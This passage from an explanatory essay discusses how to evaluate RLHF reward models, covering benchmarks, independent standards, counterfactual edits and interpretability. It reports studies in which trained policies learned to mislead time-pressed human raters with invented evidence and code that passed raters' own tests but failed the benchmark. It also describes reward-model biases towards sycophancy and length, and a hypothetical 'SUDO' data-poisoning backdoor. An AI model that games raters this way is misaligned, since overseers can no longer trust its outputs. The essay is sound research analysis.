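| Nine based on Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three based on Tulu, trained on flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two based on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three based on a different version of Llama | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the bad reward models, but a difference of nearly 19 points among the first nine made almost no difference to the policy. The three with the highest benchmark scores barely improved it. Without the models trained on flipped labels, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7. This doesn't show that a higher score causes worse training, since the highest-scoring models were also built on a different language model from the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers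 to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. They found the same pattern with other benchmarks.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, had already warned against relying on accuracy. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They then used each model in turn as the reference standard and optimised policies against the other nine. They measured success by dividing the resulting gain in the standard's score by the gain from optimising against the standard itself. If those gains were 1.5 and 2 points, the result was 0.75.

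Accuracy correlated with this fraction at 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. This setting was fairly favourable for accuracy, because random label flips don't teach a consistent shortcut the way hurried labellers might.

Wen and colleagues also found that which test pairs are most informative depends on how the reward model is used. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy predicted results better when the pairs contrasted a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, it predicted results better when they contrasted a very good response with a middling one, probably because training moves the policy towards responses of that kind. Gehrmann cites related evidence that evaluating a reward model pessimistically, by looking for its weaknesses, predicts the resulting policy better than average accuracy does. This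 is another reason to report discordant pairs separately.

Claims that a benchmark predicts these results well can rest on very few reward models. Liu and colleagues describe RM-Bench as strongly correlated with policy performance. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but it came from four reward models and could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Ma and colleagues make a similar claim based on six reward models. Their rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling, which a random ordering of six models would match or beat about a third of the time, and 0.37 for PPO, which it would match or beat about a quarter of the time. They report better results (0.92 and 0.93) on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, and their benchmark did beat two earlier ones. They also point out that they estimated each model's accuracy from hundreds of pairs, which makes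 the accuracies reliable but doesn't make up for having only six models to rank.

### A perfectly accurate model that teaches slowly

Even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee good results from reinforcement learning, because accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, while training also depends on the gaps between their scores (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*).

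Suppose a policy gives three answers to a question equally often, and their true values are 0, 0.5 and 1. A reward model scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and its scores differ widely only for answers that the policy almost never gives. It ranks every pair correctly. But its scores for the policy's usual answers hardly vary, so they provide only a weak training signal.

The relevant quantity is reward variance, the average squared distance of the policy's scores from their mean. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

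variance^(−1/3)

In the example, the true values have a variance of about 0.167 and the reward model's scores about 0.000067, which is 2,500 times smaller, so the minimum training time in their formula is about 14 times longer with the reward model. They also prove that a simplified type of policy can improve faster when trained with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly than with a perfectly accurate one. This can happen if the inaccurate model gives a very high score to one good answer that the policy already produces fairly often.

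In one experiment, an existing reward model served as the true standard, and a copy of it kept the same rankings but had smaller gaps between scores. The copy was perfectly accurate by that standard, yet the policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models, some of which ranked only about 60% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the less accurate models worked better than the true standard.

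With longer training, though, the policies trained on less accurate models stopped improving sooner and could get worse. Razin and colleagues still consider accuracy desirable and note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. They also show that a reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

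This result concerns whether a reward model is useful for training, not whether its preferences are justified. When the slow but perfectly accurate model prefers A to B, A is better, and a user who knows the model's accuracy has excellent reason to believe so. When the fast but inaccurate model prefers A to B, B is usually better, however much the policy improves. A disappointing PPO run is therefore weak evidence that a reward model fails to follow quality, and a successful run is weak evidence that its preference on any given pair can be trusted.

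### How a test can answer the argument from origins

A good held-out test can justify trust in a reward model regardless of how its preferences arose, because Kahane's version of the argument from origins allows for good reasons found later.

Such a test needs discordant pairs for every shortcut that anyone has reason to suspect. A doubter can always propose another untested shortcut, but testing in several domains helps answer this objection. In answers from a single forum, many features may go with quality, such as length, a confident tone or a link to a source. They are less likely to go with quality in the same way across medical advice, program code and children's stories. If a reward model does well on all of these, the doubter has to find one shortcut that works everywhere or explain how training combined several. Either is still possible, but it is no longer enough to say that training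 could have produced these preferences anyway.

The pairs should also use questions written after the developers finished training, because those questions can't have been in the training data and nobody could have tuned the model to them. A developer who keeps using the same test to choose between versions gradually loses this advantage, even if the model never trains on the test pairs.

If a reward model gets 90% of discordant pairs right in a large, varied held-out sample with reliable labels, a user has good reason to trust its preferences on similar pairs, even if nobody knows how it makes them. Editing one feature of a response at a time would show more directly what affects the score.

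Agreement with held-out labels supports the reward model's preferences only on pairs like the ones tested, and a test can easily miss rare failures. If one response in 1,000 has invented sources, a random sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, the reward model could give every such response its highest score without lowering its test accuracy. Adding responses with invented sources to the test would expose this fault, but testers would have to think of checking for it first.

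## Choosing a standard that is independent of the training

A held-out test supports trust in a reward model only if the test's labels are reliable. If someone doubts the model because they doubt its labellers, more labels from the same people can't resolve that doubt. Philosophers have worried about this kind of circular check since antiquity, and a fuel gauge example published in 2000 illustrates the problem.

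### The fuel gauge

*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) retells an example from Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable and no other way to find out how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. She then compares this belief with the reading and counts the reading as correct. The next day the gauge reads "¼" and she does the same. After ten days she has counted every reading as correct, so she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

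Her conclusion is true, but a gauge jammed at "full" would have had the same record. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping. *Epistemic Circularity*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses one diagnosis, which is that her conclusion isn't sensitive: she would have reached it even if the gauge had been unreliable. The procedure is even less useful to someone who already has a reason to distrust the gauge, because that reason also casts doubt on the beliefs that make up the record.

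Vogel meant the example as an objection to reliabilism. Roxanne's gauge, eyesight and reasoning are all reliable, so every step she takes seems acceptable under reliabilism. Stewart Cohen argues that any theory will make this sort of knowledge too easy unless it holds that a source can give people knowledge only if they know the source is reliable. Barnett thinks Roxanne goes wrong earlier than most people suppose, on the first day, when she believes the tank is full because an unchecked gauge reads "full". If he is right, a developer who filters a dataset with an untested reward model makes the same mistake as one who uses the model to grade itself.

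Under a strict version of Cohen's principle, we have to check every source before using it, including whatever we use to check it. According to the encyclopedia, this problem has no fully satisfactory answer for basic sources like perception and memory. Roxanne's problem is much easier because she can put a dipstick in the tank. She has to rely on her eyes to read it, but her doubt was about the gauge, and a faulty gauge doesn't affect what she sees on the dipstick.

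### Two dials on one float

A reward model can be tested against new labels from the same raters. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, so the comparison is worth making. But if the raters have a consistent bias, the reward model may have learned it from them, and the two can agree while both are wrong. Labels from a language model trained on similar preferences have this problem too, even if another company built that model.

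A standard can be quite inaccurate and still be useful, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's. Suppose each pair has a definite better answer, the reward model picks it with probability a, and the test labels are wrong with probability e. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, then:

agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 20% of the labels are wrong and the reward model agrees with 74% of all the labels, its accuracy a is 0.90. The developer can therefore calculate how much the test score understates the model's accuracy, which here is 16 percentage points.

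Without independence, the same two numbers are consistent with any accuracy from 54%, if the reward model repeats every one of the labellers' mistakes, to 94%, if it is never wrong on the mislabelled pairs. More test pairs of the same kind would make the 74% more precise but would not narrow that range.

### Raters with three minutes

Ordinary raters are the usual standard, but there has long been evidence that they miss errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites three studies from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or verbose. It also tests whether training a policy on a reward derived from human judgements makes the policy's mistakes harder to spot.

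The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a given problem. The researchers trained the policies with PPO and then hired people to judge each policy's outputs from before and after training. The story task had 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the programming task had 10, all students with programming experience. The readers had the story and three minutes, which is far too little to read all of it. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

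The team tried three rewards. For the questions, it used one reward model trained on human verdicts on this task and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the team first watched people judge code. These people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
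|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in which questions it failed. Carelessness doesn't explain the increase either, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code.

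The trained policy still invented evidence, but more convincingly than before. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters resorted to running tests. One program passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

The raters' verdicts on programs also provide some direct evidence that they made some of the same errors. One rater's verdicts correlated with another's at 0.63, but with correctness at only 0.49. A developer who checked these raters against each other would have overestimated their reliability.

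### A reward model without the story

Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the original paper in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the blog track of ICLR, the machine learning conference where the original had appeared. They had set out to build on the experiment, and noticed that their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

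The reason was in the code. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. The policy was given only the beginning of the story, which GPT-4o judged too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. So the policy usually couldn't determine which answer was right, and the reward models couldn't check its argument against the story.

This is a rare case where a premise of the argument from origins holds almost by construction. If someone rewrote the story so that the other answer became correct, the reward model would receive the same text and give the same score. Its preference could still be weak evidence of which answer is correct if arguments for correct answers tend to be more convincing.

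Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed at around 50%.

They attribute the original effect in this setting entirely to the missing text, but their own results don't fully support this. When they removed the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, as expected. However, they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell, as it had when they reproduced the original result. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the fall in accuracy must also have depended on the older language model or another detail of the set-up.

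According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the reward model's limited information as realistic, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids for checking an argument, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. Their reply seems only partly right to me. Hurried raters do often lack the relevant source, but a paper about what standard training does by accident has to state when its reward model lacks it too.

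Much of the original study still holds. Its raters were wrong on about four in ten questions even before the policy was trained, and nobody has repeated or disputed its measurements of them. Three-minute judgments of long stories are therefore a poor standard, however the policy came to write its arguments. The programming result also stands for now, but nobody has re-run that experiment without its length limits, which cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and may have encouraged dense code.

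The study is no longer good evidence that ordinary training on questions like these makes the policy more persuasive without changing its accuracy. But the re-examination included no human raters, so it doesn't show that the corrected policy is harmless. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still be unusually convincing when it is wrong.

### Experts, checks and outcomes

A developer who distrusts ordinary raters has other standards to choose from, but none of them covers everything.

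| Standard | What it covers | Mistakes it may share with the training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary raters | Almost any response | Haste, a liking for length or confidence, missing information |
| Experts with time and sources | Questions with specialists or documents to consult | Outdated beliefs that are also in the pretraining text, a taste for jargon |
| Checkable answers | Maths, code and some instructions | Gaps in the checks, if the same checks supplied the training labels |
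| Later outcomes | Advice and work whose results become visible | User approval, if the outcome is a rating or a return visit |

Time to read may matter more than expertise. The reference answers for the story questions came from groups of three to five people with unlimited reading time, and the raters who had only three minutes were also experienced readers. Experts also need the source, because an expert who sees only the policy's argument is in much the same position as the reward model that was not given the story.

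Labels that experts make slowly are expensive, but a few hundred can show whether a reward model shares its raters' mistakes. Suppose experts relabel 300 held-out pairs and overturn 60 of the original labels. A reward model that is right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the raters', should agree with about 6 of the 60 overturned labels. If it agrees with 50, it has learned the raters' mistakes. This test works without knowing how the raters went wrong, but it misses any mistake the experts also make.

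Automated tests avoid the errors that human raters make when they are tired or flattered, but somebody still has to write the tests. The programming benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem, and the reward used only the two easiest. A policy could do well on those two without improving on the full set. If a developer trains a reward model on labels from one set of tests, the evaluation should use tests that somebody else wrote.

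Even a perfect check may cover only part of what people want from a response. Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. These policies gave more correct answers, and the rate at which raters approved wrong answers rose much less than before. But on the story questions the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the training did not improve the explanations. Raters often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. A reward model that matched this standard exactly would have no basis for preferring a clear explanation to a muddled one for the same answer.

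Later outcomes can settle questions that nobody can judge at the time, such as whether a repair will last or a study plan will help a student pass. However, people see only what followed from the answer they used, not what would have followed from the alternative. Developers can estimate the difference by randomly assigning users one of two kinds of answer, but they would need over 9,000 users for each kind to reliably detect a rise in success from 60% to 62%. They can therefore use outcomes to test a general preference, such as one for longer study plans, much more easily than a preference between two particular responses.

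The choice of outcome also matters. A thumbs-up comes after the response, but it is still approval, and the user may have missed the same error a paid rater would. Chandna and colleagues doubt the evidence about paid raters, but they accept that optimising for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people.

### When several reward models agree

Instead of applying an independent standard, developers sometimes train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and treat agreement among them as a sign that the score is safe to use. Whether that agreement is a reliable sign depends on why the models make mistakes.

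Suppose five reward models are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, then when all five agree, they are right more than 99.9% of the time. Now suppose half of each model's mistakes have a common cause, perhaps that labellers consistently mistook confidence for quality, so that all five are wrong together on 10% of pairs. Each model is as accurate as before, but when all five agree, they are now right only about 83% of the time.

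Adding models doesn't fix this. A majority vote can never be right on more than 90% of pairs, because every new model is wrong on the same 10%. Unanimous verdicts also become less reliable. With 20 models, only 46% of them are right, because 20 models rarely all get an ordinary pair right, so most unanimous verdicts come from the pairs that every model gets wrong.

Training the same base model on the same labels with different random starting weights removes some accidents of training, but the resulting reward models still share the labels and the base model. Changing the base model helps more, since reward models built on Gemma and Llama can differ even with identical labels. But if the labels are consistently wrong, both will tend to learn the error. If the labellers change and the base model stays the same, the reward models can still share errors that come from the base model. Even base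 models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

Disagreement within an ensemble is more informative than agreement, because a developer can send the disputed pairs to an expert. An expert should also check some of the pairs on which all the models agree, because a mistake that all of them share can only occur there.

### When raters reasonably disagree

So far, each pair has had a better answer that a standard could identify. But many questions have no answer that everybody should accept as better. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined how seven open reward models score opinions on such questions, using American survey data that covers 60 demographic groups and 493 questions.

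For each question, Elle had a reward model score every possible answer and converted the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Elle then measured how far these shares were from a group's actual answers. Suppose a question has three options in order, "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". A group splits 50/30/20 and the model's shares are 20/30/50. Turning one distribution into the other means moving 30% of the answers by two steps, a distance of 0.6. The largest possible distance is 2, so the alignment is 1 − 0.6/2, or 0.7.

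How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, of people's conversations with language models, overall alignment ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But when the groups were ranked by alignment, the order tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

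Elle takes this as a sign of consistent social bias, and it may be, but some of the agreement could come from the measure. A reward model that gave every option the same score would produce an even split, so it would align best with the most evenly divided groups. Seven such models would rank the groups identically without having learned anything about anyone's opinions. The models are also fairly old, since Elle collected most of the data in 2024.

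Adding a description of a person to the prompt did little to make the reward models match the opinions of that person's group. Elle tried this in three ways, covering 180 groups, and most models matched a group better without the description. This is a practical problem for anyone who hopes to handle disagreement by describing the user to a single reward model.

Some apparent differences of opinion have a correct answer. One of Elle's other tests describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. In one version the Christian man confesses. In the other the text doesn't say who did it, so the correct answer is "unknown". Beaver, one of the seven models, never preferred "unknown" in this test. A developer can call that a mistake without taking sides on a matter of taste.

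A simpler view is that, for genuine matters of taste, the standard is what people prefer on reflection. If someone has read two poems about a goldfish carefully and likes one more, there is no further fact about which is better for them. On this view, the argument from origins is much weaker, as it is when "better" means rater approval.

The view is plausible, but it depends heavily on the qualifier "on reflection". A labeller who gets through fifty poems in an hour may pick the one in a pair that rhymes, then prefer the other after rereading both the next day. Hurried labels can therefore be mistaken even about taste, by the labeller's own standard. A developer can test for this by giving the same people more time and information. If their choices change or converge, the original labels partly reflected haste or ignorance. If they still disagree, a difference in taste or values becomes the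 more likely explanation.

A single score can't suit everyone when people still disagree after careful thought. Suppose 60% prefer a blunt letter of complaint and 40% prefer a polite one. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores the blunt letter about 0.41 higher, because sigmoid(0.41) is 0.60. The gap accurately reflects how many people prefer each letter, but best-of-n sampling always picks the higher score, so the 40% who prefer the polite letter get the blunt one too. The score is a poor guide for them, even though nothing went wrong with the labels or the training.

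## Tests that change one feature at a time

An independent standard can show how often a reward model prefers the worse response, but not which features of the responses caused these errors. To identify those features, researchers use counterfactual pairs, in which an edited response should differ from the original in one chosen feature and as little else as possible.

### Padding an answer and getting a date wrong

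A full test needs two kinds of edits. One changes a suspected shortcut feature while holding quality fixed, for example by padding an answer with words that add nothing. The other changes quality while holding the shortcut feature fixed, for example by replacing a correct date with a wrong one. If the reward model follows quality, padding should not change the score, and the wrong date should lower it.

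Suppose a researcher makes both edits to three answers:

| | Original score | Score after padding | Score with a wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Answer 2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Answer 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The average effect of a feature on the score is

effect = E[R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)]

where R is the score, x is the prompt, y₁ is the response with the feature, y₀ is the same response without it, and E means the average over many prompts and responses. In the example, padding adds 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so its average effect is 0.3. The wrong date has an average effect of −1.0. This model responds to both, but much more to the date. An average can also hide a lot, since a feature that adds a point to half the responses and takes a point off the rest has an average effect of zero.

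In the two-feature model, the labels determined only a + b, but anyone who can query the finished model can measure a by correcting an answer and b by padding one. These edits also bear on the argument from origins, because if the score reliably falls when an answer gets worse, then it depends on the answer's quality, however strange the model's training was.

### When an edit changes too much

Comparing the average scores of long and short responses, though easier than editing them, mixes the effect of length with the effects of everything correlated with length. Asking a language model to rewrite each response avoids this problem, but the rewriter usually changes more than it was asked to.

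Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* that rewriting a text to change one feature can change others too. They tested a feature that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to reviews that did. A reward model gave one of these reviews −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the corrected typos could also explain the difference.

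The researchers address this by rewriting the review a second time. GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, which gave a review like the original but without typos. It scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. Both versions have been through GPT-4o, so the other changes it makes tend to cancel out. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimates drifted further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimates stayed close to it.

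The proof that this works assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score separately, without altering the effect of the feature being tested. Both assumptions are doubtful for length. A rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one, so the two versions can differ in content even after a second rewrite.

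When Reber and colleagues tested leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than a comparison of average scores suggested. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That caution applies to the correlations between score and length that Singhal and colleagues found, which could partly reflect other things that longer answers contain. But a later study that used the same double rewrite found that reward models favoured longer answers more than people did.

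### Five ways to make an answer look better

That study, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), tested length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness questions were mostly about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a fault.

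GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. Three people compared the two rewrites. Paid raters did this for four of the features, and the researchers did so for vagueness because those questions needed expertise. Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, scored the same pairs.

| Feature | Reward models preferred the exaggerated version | People preferred it |
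|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

On average, the reward models preferred the exaggerated version just over 60% of the time, and their preference conflicted with that of most raters on 39.4% of pairs. The 60% includes the strong preference for structure, which people shared, so it doesn't measure error. The reward models chose jargon less than half the time, but people chose it far less often, so jargon is a clearer case of bias.

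The 39.4% should also be read with care, because the raters often disagreed with each other. The agreement rates in the paper imply that, leaving out ties, all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, less than the 25% expected from random voting. A reward model's failure to predict such a majority is therefore weak evidence against it. The difference between the overall rates is better evidence. Random voting would pull people's rate towards 50%, so it can't explain why they chose the longer version only a third of the time.

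The edits didn't always change only one feature. In the paper's example of added length, the longer answer about exercise also adds mentions of 30 minutes of daily activity and the hormone cortisol. But people saw the same additions, so the extra content doesn't by itself explain why reward models favored the longer versions more than people did.

Three language models used as judges had some of the same biases and a stronger bias towards sycophancy, preferring the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time. *One Bias After Another* also found biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models.

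Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for a source in the Skywork data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Training may therefore have turned a slight preference in the labels into a stronger one, but these associations don't show that it did.

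### Changing the words but not the ranking

Some edits can expose a reward model's mistake without new human labels. If an edit doesn't change which of two responses is better, but the model's preference flips, then at least one of its two preferences is wrong.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied this idea to pairs from the original RewardBench. They devised 28 changes that should preserve the meaning, or at least the ranking, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typos, or putting ten quotation marks on each side of it. They usually changed both responses the same way, so any damage to the style would affect both. They tested ten leading reward models, large and small. All ten lost accuracy, and some did worse than guessing after certain changes. The conventional reward model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

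One change also exposed a flaw in the benchmark. In its maths pairs, the correct solution always put the final answer in a box, while the incorrect one always put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped these formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. So part of the original score came from formatting, although 73% is still well above chance.

Some of the changes are more informative than others. One adds the comment "# bad" after every line of a correct program and "# good" after every line of an incorrect one. The comments don't affect what the programs do, but few people would write them. Paraphrasing is a more realistic test, and it lowered accuracy less. For a reward model that the team had trained in the standard way, accuracy fell by 5 to 12 points across four categories of pairs, compared with an average of 9 to 22 points for the other changes.

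A reward model can pass a paraphrase test without ranking answers by quality. A model that always prefers the longer answer would keep most of its rankings, because the longer answer usually stays longer after a paraphrase. Testers also need edits that make an answer better or worse.

### What would flip this preference?

Edits can also help explain a single preference. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) use a language model to make the preferred response worse, or the rejected one better, in 15 respects such as clarity, correctness and harmlessness. They then check which edits flip the preference.

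In one example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam, and the reward model prefers "Revise bonding types and practise with a friend" to a vague suggestion to read a book. Making the preferred answer less specific lowers its score but doesn't change the preference, whereas changing "practise with" to "copy from" does. This suggests that, in this comparison, encouragement to cheat affects the model's preference more than missing detail. Repeating these edits over many comparisons shows how often each kind flips the model's preferences.

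### Biases that nobody thought to test

Someone has to choose the 15 attributes, just as Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features, and a reward model may depend on something that isn't on either list.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), researchers automated the search with a language model that proposes possible biases in plain words and refines them over repeated rounds. The method recovered known biases and found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favours responses with redundant spacing or invented content. The same series of models had the top score in the RewardBench 2 results described earlier, so strong held-out accuracy did not rule out faults like these. The researchers also planted biases to check how many the search would find, but they could only plant biases they were able to describe, and the search might do worse on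 stranger ones.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search that starts from a reward model's preferences on just 50 pairs. The search generates possible explanations, filters them with counterfactual edits, and groups those that remain into six suspected biases. Training on data designed to counter those biases improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks and mostly preserved their general performance.

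Another approach, from *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (2025), needs no list of features. It uses the reward model's scores to steer a language model towards responses that the reward model misjudges. This found failures more effectively than edits made without reference to the reward model. However, it produces examples of mistakes, and somebody still has to work out what they have in common.

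Searches can also examine a dataset's labels, as *UNMASK* (2026) does with RewardBench 2. In the safety questions, a response's odds of being preferred were 161 times higher if it contained an apologetic refusal. That could teach a reward model to score apologies higher, but refusing is often the right response to an unsafe request, so the feature isn't simply a shortcut. In the questions about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features passed the test. The search couldn't determine whether the labels had no surface pattern or had one that these features couldn't express.

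### Training on counterfactual pairs

Developers can change the training data so that a shortcut no longer predicts the label, and they may not need to know what the shortcut is. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) added training pairs that reuse responses written for other prompts. In these pairs, a response written for the prompt is labeled better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses are labeled a tie. If one borrowed response is long and the other short, the tie trains the reward model to give no weight to length alone. In the two-feature model, such ties would set b to 0, and training on the original pairs would then raise a to the full 2.2. In the paper's experiment, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%.

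However, a large network is more flexible than the two-feature model. It could fit all the added pairs by favouring long answers only when they are on topic. The borrowed responses would still tie, but the preference for length would remain among on-topic answers, which are the ones that matter.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to decide how much each pair should count in training. Simple rules remove surface features, such as formatting and wordiness, from the preferred response. The method then measures how much the preferred response's lead over the rejected one changes. If the lead drops from 1.0 to 0.4, the change is 0.6 and the pair gets a weight of 0.4 instead of 1. If the edit flips the preference, the weight falls further, but never below 0.1. The method keeps updating the weights because the model's dependence on surface features changes as it learns. Weights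 calculated once, before training, gave worse results than ordinary training.

The method raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 41.3% to 50.0% with a 4-billion-parameter base model, and from 49.8% to 54.4% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on the easy pairs hardly changed, so the reward models seem to have become more responsive to correctness instead of just scoring plain answers higher. However, the method edits only the preferred responses, and the team acknowledges that the edits may sometimes remove useful information.

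Labellers can also help by giving reasons for their preferences. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot that must pick up a large box. In every training comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue, so the labels can't show whether size or colour matters. A labeller can make clear that size matters by adding "because it picks up the large box". Their method divides the model's representation of each robot behaviour into a part that matches the stated reason and a remainder, and trains the model to base its preference mainly on the matching part. On tests with changed conditions, such as swapped colours, its reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives.

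This depends on labellers knowing and stating their real reasons. A hurried labeller who picked an answer because it was long might sincerely say they picked it because it was thorough. The reason is much easier to check for robots and boxes.

### Passing a test after training for it

Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained their reward models with added pairs in which the response with an exaggerated feature always lost. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. The improvements were statistically significant for jargon and vagueness but not for length, and disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. This training could teach a reward model to penalise a feature even where people like it, as they liked structure.

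GPT-4o produced both the training edits and the test edits from similar instructions. A retrained reward model could therefore do better on the test edits by learning to recognise how GPT-4o exaggerates, without getting better at judging quality.

Suppose 95% of reward models that follow quality would pass a padding test, but only 10% of those that rely on shortcuts would. If the two types are equally common, passing raises the probability that a model follows quality from 50% to about 90%. Now suppose developers train all the models on the kind of padded answers used in the test, and 80% of the shortcut models then pass. Passing now raises the probability to only about 54%. The original doubt about training now applies to the test result too, because the training would probably have produced a pass either way.

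Success on a different type of edit is better evidence. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase, by adding a penalty to the loss:

α × (score of response − score of paraphrase)²

The model also lost less accuracy than the standard model when tested on changes it had never trained on. On ordinary chat pairs, these changes reduced its accuracy by 8.3 points on average, compared with 15.9 for the standard model. On reasoning pairs, the drop was 16.6 points, compared with 21.9. However, its accuracy on the unedited chat pairs was slightly lower, at 90.5% compared with 93.6%.

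Developers should also test on pairs that nobody edited. The 1,000 real comparisons in *BiasReducer*, in which people chose the shorter answer, contain no rewritten responses, so a reward model can't pass by recognising a rewriter's style. They should test features other than the one they set out to fix, too. According to the full title of *Reward Bias Substitution*, correcting a single bias can redirect optimisation pressure, so a model that stops rewarding padding could start rewarding something else.

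## Interpretability: looking for what the score depends on

Edited pairs test only the changes somebody thought to make. If an attacker tampered with the training data so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt reversed a reward model's preferences, the model would look normal on every test without that word. But something inside the model must cause the reversal, so a researcher who could follow its calculations might find the problem before anyone wrote a prompt that triggered it.

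Interpretability is the study of these calculations. It could show which properties of a response a reward model represents, and which of those affect the score. That would help people predict scores for responses unlike any in a test set. It could also show whether a model that ranks a pair correctly does so for a reason that applies to other pairs.

### From a hidden state to a score

Reward models are easier to study than language models in one respect, because their last step is so simple. The network turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The linear head then computes a weighted sum:

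r = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant.

A linear probe is a direction among the hidden states that goes with some property of the text. To make one for length, a researcher can:

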